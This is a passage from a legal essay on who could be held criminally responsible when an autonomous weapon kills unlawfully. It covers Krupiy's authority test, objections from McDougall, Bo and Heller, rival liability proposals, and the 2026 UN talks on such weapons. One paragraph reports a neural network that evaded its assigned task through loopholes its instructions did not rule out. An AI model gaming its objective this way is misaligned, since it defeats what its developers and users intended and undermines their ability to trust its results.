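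The designer meets the test most easily. The failure occurred in the authorisation step, which governs how control passes from operator to machine, so whoever designed that step had authority over integration. If the same person also approved the target-selection software, they satisfy both limbs, and it does not matter whether the test joins them with "and" or "or". An engineer who worked only on the robot's wheels would satisfy neither. This result is uncomfortable because the designer had tried to prevent exactly this event, and it shows how much depends on the separate question of fault.

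At the manufacturer, a court would look for the officer who approved the robot for sale or decided how thoroughly to test the switch between modes. Through the design team, that officer exercised authority over both the weapon and its integration. A finance director who approved the company's overall budget without deciding anything about the robot would probably fall outside the test. The whole company might also fall outside it if the armed forces had rewritten the authorisation software after delivery. The court would then look at whoever ordered and designed the change.

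The operator exercised authority over the robot by sending it out. However, "in the circumstances" could refer to the whole mission or only to the moment of the attack. On the second reading, the operator comes within the first limb only if an alert appeared in time to stop the robot. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* considers a similar problem, in which a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks attacks a bus full of civilians and its users do not stop it. If "and" joins the limbs, the prosecutor would also need evidence that the operator had affected the integration, such as by muting the alerts.

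A commander who ordered the search exercised authority over the robot through the operator. The commander would also satisfy the second limb by assigning one operator to watch six robots, or by sending out someone trained only on an older version. A commander who received the robot with its crew, training and procedures already fixed, and followed them, would meet the test only if "or" joins its limbs.

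The case for including the defence official depends on what the policy said. An official who allowed forces to field robots with a dormant autonomous mode, and set the standard for the authorisation step, exercised authority over both the weapon and its integration through the people who applied the policy. If the policy had banned any robot capable of switching modes and a unit used one anyway, the case would be weak, because the official had prohibited the use that led to the death.

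The choice between "and" and "or" matters most for the political leader. A leader who approved the robot's deployment exercised authority over it through the entire military hierarchy, which could be enough under "or". Under "and", a prosecutor would also need to connect the leader with the relationship between robot and operator. Leaders rarely make decisions at that level of detail, but one might have personally approved a plan to cut the number of operators, or waived a requirement for human authorisation to deploy the robots sooner.

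## Objections to the framework and rival proposals

Krupiy's authority test identifies people who might have to answer for a crime, but it does not settle what a prosecutor must prove about their state of mind. McDougall's 2019 article and Marta Bo's *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* bear directly on that omission, although neither cites Krupiy. Their arguments, and those of the scholars they discuss, can be used to test her framework but are not replies to it.

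### A killing that nobody foresaw

McDougall poses a hard case that involves none of the ordinary kinds of wrongdoing. The weapon has passed the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, and testing has shown that forces can use it lawfully. Nobody has programmed or deployed it to break the law. Because the weapon learns, it then does something nobody predicted and kills civilians before any human has a realistic chance to stop it. She accepts that such a weapon may be a long way off.

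Some of the scholars Krupiy discusses deny that an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack could leave nobody accountable. Michael Schmitt wrote in 2013 that robots "will not 'go rogue'", and compared a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a missile that loses its guidance. Charles Dunlap argued that commanders already commit a punishable breach if they deploy a weapon they expect to attack in ways they cannot foresee. Timothy McFarland reasoned that an attack is unlawful if nobody can take enough precautions to ensure that it strikes only legal targets, and that anyone who does take them has enough control over the weapon to answer for the result.

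If they are right, existing law already covers whoever deployed the weapon, and Krupiy's framework is unnecessary. Their argument works well for a weapon that its users know to be erratic, but less well for one that performed reliably in every test. McDougall points out that no software testing is exhaustive. In her view, the law of war also does not require a weapon to be perfect, as long as its errors are of the kind that human soldiers also make in difficult cases. A state could therefore deploy a weapon lawfully, and it could still fail unexpectedly.

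She gives the example of a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google used to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The network found ways to avoid the task that its instructions had not ruled out. Schmitt himself wrote in 2015 that very advanced systems might learn the "wrong lesson". Later in the same thesis, McFarland describes highly autonomous weapons for whose actions nobody would be criminally responsible. Such cases may be rare, but nobody has shown that they are impossible.

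### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

Kevin Jon Heller accepts that some killings by autonomous weapons would go unpunished, but he does not think this counts against the weapons. According to Bo, Heller's 2023 article compares these killings with killings by soldiers. A soldier who genuinely but wrongly believes that a vehicle is an enemy tank commits no war crime by attacking it. Nor does a soldier whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, provided the soldier did not suspect it might. Heller would worry about an accountability gap only if it were larger than the one armies already have, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

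Bo agrees that armies already have such a gap, but not that states should accept it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states disagree about what error rate to tolerate in a machine. It is also often hard to say whether a person or the software made an error, because people choose and label the training data, and the software then influences what people decide. She cites a user of Lavender, the Israeli system that nominates targets, who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If such a strike kills a civilian by mistake, classing the mistake as either human or mechanical would be arbitrary.

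She also quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in conventional air strikes. The person who estimates civilian casualties may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the estimate was sound. Both can blame the intelligence. This example supports Krupiy's decision to examine a whole network of people, but it also points to a risk, because adding defendants gives each of them more people to blame.

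Heller's comparison is a good argument against banning autonomous weapons solely because of the accountability gap. It is a weaker objection to Krupiy's framework, which does not depend on machines making more mistakes than soldiers. Mistakes by machines and soldiers also differ in scale. Paul Scharre, whom McDougall quotes, warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon could recur in every weapon of the same type, so that large numbers fail at once. One exhausted soldier's mistake does not spread through an army. The decisions of designers and buyers therefore matter more with autonomous weapons, and Krupiy is right to include people far from the battlefield.

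### Authority without fault

Establishing that a killing was unlawful does not establish who is to blame for it. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, proposes "imputed accountability" to connect these two judgements. Authority could also connect them, and in McDougall's hard case it would identify several people. As in the running example, the designer and the company officer who approved the weapon for sale would probably meet Krupiy's test, though neither intended the deaths or was careless. If authority is enough for guilt, a court must convict them, but if the prosecutor must also prove fault, the court must acquit them and the accountability gap remains.

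McDougall reports that the main objection to creating a special autonomous weapons crime with a lower mental element is that convictions would be scapegoating, because the operator, commander or programmer might not be truly culpable. Bo describes something similar in civilian life. After some aviation accidents, people continued to hold the pilot responsible even though automated systems had taken over much of the control of the flight. She finds the same tendency in some autonomous vehicle accidents.

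Pilots and operators get the blame because they are closest to the accident. Krupiy's best reply is that her framework would counteract this tendency, because its authority test directs prosecutors to the people who decided what the operator could see and do. Those people usually have more freedom than the operator. A defence official can refuse to field a weapon, and a manufacturer can delay a sale. Krupiy could add that anyone who accepts authority over a lethal machine also accepts the risk that it will go wrong.

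This answer works when the wrong person would otherwise take the blame, but it does not justify convicting the right person for an event that he or she took every reasonable step to prevent. Accepting a risk can be a fair reason to make someone pay compensation, but a war crimes conviction condemns the person for a grave wrong. Distributing the blame would not help, since convicting six careful people is worse than convicting one. The threat of conviction could not make them more careful, because they had already taken every reasonable precaution, so it could only deter them from building or using the weapon.

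As a compromise, which McDougall mentions in a footnote, Jens Ohlin suggests prosecuting commanders for recklessness under a new offence defined as less culpable than the core international crimes. Krupiy could adopt this to make the penalty fit the fault, but it would still lead to an acquittal in the hard case, where nobody was reckless.

### The difficulty of trying designers and manufacturers

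Even a careless designer would be hard to convict under current law, because a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. McFarland and Tim McCormack, whose study McDougall summarises, note that developers usually finish their work before the relevant conflict begins. In the running example, the programmer might have written the robot's authorisation step years before the war in which it failed. The problem is smaller for a company that keeps updating the software during the fighting.

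McFarland and McCormack also consider treating developers as accessories. This would require proof of the developer's purpose, and they found that courts had not clearly recognised aiding and abetting that takes place before the main crime. They suggest changing the law so that preparatory work counts if the crime is completed during an armed conflict, and clarifying what an accessory must know or intend. McDougall replies that these changes would still leave no principal offender.

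Krupiy's approach has an advantage here. If a legislator made authority an independent basis for liability, the prosecutor could charge the designer without first finding a guilty soldier. The law would still have to cover work done in peacetime.

Proving causation would be difficult too. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, but she warns that opaque software may make this impossible to determine. There may also be no single developer. Jack Beard, whom McDougall quotes, expects these weapons to combine many programs, written by people who may not know of each other. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could not avoid the problem by charging the company, since the court tries only natural persons.

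### Whom the rival proposals would blame

McDougall discusses proposals by Peter Margulies, Geoffrey Corn, Neha Jain and Hin-Yan Liu, each of whom would change the law to cover a particular group of people. Hughes instead relies on layers of control under existing law. The table compares these proposals with Krupiy's, and its last column shows the result of each in the hard case, in which everyone took due care.

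| Proposal | Who would answer | Standard | Likely result in the hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margulies | Commanders who supervise the weapon | Command responsibility extended to machines, with a duty of "dynamic diligence" | Acquittal |
| Corn | Officials who buy and field the weapon | Objectively foreseeable failures in reviewing and validating it | Acquittal |
| Jain | The commander who authorises its use in an operation | Gross failure to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Acquittal |
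| Liu | Whoever introduces the weapon into the conflict | Strict liability, with no need to prove fault | Conviction |
| Hughes | People at several layers of control, including weapon reviewers | Existing law | Acquittal |
| Krupiy | People in six roles | Authority, with the mental element unsettled | Depends on whether the court requires fault |

Margulies is the most specific about what a responsible person must do. Under his proposal, a commander would need technical expertise and a dedicated command structure, and would have to monitor the weapon in real time and review its results frequently. The weapon would operate within limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm, and people would have to be able to understand its choice of targets. McDougall doubts that this would lead to many more convictions, because a commander who met these requirements would have done nothing wrong,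 and prosecutors could probably charge one who flouted them as a perpetrator, without using command responsibility.

The ICC's 2018 acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba gives another reason for doubt. The appeals judges acquitted him partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. They also warned against using hindsight to list measures a commander might have taken. A commander whose robot was out of radio contact could make the same argument.

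Corn and Jain focus on decisions people make before the weapon is in action, when there is still time to think. McDougall agrees that the person who approves a weapon bears more responsibility than the one ordered to switch it on. Corn and Jain both argue that their proposals would encourage due diligence, regardless of how many prosecutions followed. But both proposals apply only when someone has failed to take proper care, so neither closes the gap in McDougall's hard case.

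Liu compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers and argues that the law should punish people for bringing irresponsible entities into a war. McDougall objects that the ban on recruiting children exists to protect the children, not the people they might harm. She adds that strict liability would in effect ban autonomous weapons. Krupiy's framework would have a similar effect if authority alone were enough for guilt. The effect would be somewhat weaker, because her defendants would face trial only after the weapon had brought about a crime.

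The proposals that rely on existing law have a practical advantage because they do not need a new treaty. Scharf and Bazzy suggested in 2026 that judges adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices, which would also not need one. But judges cannot extend those rules very far without convicting people for conduct that was lawful at the time.

Bo predicts that as people move from firing weapons to supervising them, war crimes law will focus more on failures to supervise and on risks that the accused could have foreseen. Krupiy's framework would fit such a law if each of her six roles had its own duties, as detailed as those Margulies sets out for commanders.

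### McDougall's policy argument

McDougall concludes that states cannot use the accountability gap to decide whether to ban autonomous weapons. The criminal law can be amended to make someone liable for every unlawful killing, if states want that. States must first decide whether they can tolerate the risk that a carefully tested weapon will kill civilians unlawfully. If they cannot, they must choose who will answer for it.

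She also thinks it is backwards to argue from the accountability gap to a ban. States have almost always prohibited conduct under another branch of international law before making it an international crime. She represented Australia in negotiations that added several weapons to the Rome Statute, including biological weapons and blinding lasers in 2017, and most of the states involved treated an existing prohibition as a key consideration. No such prohibition covers autonomous weapons as a class. She adds that if states had to ban every practice that could lead to unlawful but unpunishable deaths, they would have to ban human soldiers.

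Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) recommends landmines as a guide for dealing with AI weapons, since mines also kill without regard to who sets them off. The comparison is useful, but it shows how slowly criminal law can follow a weapons treaty. Many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, and when McDougall wrote, a proposal to make their use a crime under the Rome Statute had still not succeeded.

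McDougall's point about the proper order is a stronger objection to Liu than to Krupiy. Liu would punish people for introducing a weapon that is not yet illegal, whereas Krupiy would change who answers for crimes that the law of war already forbids, such as attacking civilians. Since she is proposing a reform, she can also agree that the choice belongs to states.

### The UN talks of 2026

States have not yet made that choice. On September 4, 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible international instrument on LAWS. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the elements include "measures related to responsibility and accountability", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

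An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), sets out the approach in detail. It keeps the group's earlier principle that humans remain accountable throughout a weapon's life cycle. States would have to ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents that might involve violations. They should also provide understandable interfaces and train their personnel. Krupiy's test covers both under the weapon's integration with its operator. But the draft would create no new crime, because it leaves individual responsibility to "applicable international law".

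Other parts of the draft would make McDougall's hard case less likely. They would prohibit forces from using a LAWS whose effects those forces could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the weapon could not significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. An official who fielded a weapon without that safeguard would depart from a published standard, which a prosecutor could use as evidence of fault.

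It is uncertain how much of this survived. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text lacked important paragraphs. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The accountability provisions did have support. In a United Nations transcript of talks on what appears to be a late draft, one delegation backed the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. In another transcript, Turkey said the references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond existing law.

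The September report also contains an agreed description of a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", which could complicate Krupiy's list of roles. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons this combination may change with the circumstances. For example, one sensor may detect a target while another part of the network confirms it. Such a weapon might have dozens of designers and manufacturers who never worked on the same product. The most important decision might then be how to connect the parts, and armed forces could make that decision during an operation.

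Campaigners wanted the talks to move on to a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress states had made. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

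The review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the outcome. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

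States would have to amend the Rome Statute before the ICC could prosecute anyone on the basis of Krupiy's six roles, even if they adopted a binding agreement like the 2025 draft. The United States and Russia can block a treaty mandate in the weapons talks, but they could not veto an amendment to the Statute because they are not parties to it. However, the court can try their nationals only in limited circumstances, such as when the crime takes place on a member state's territory.
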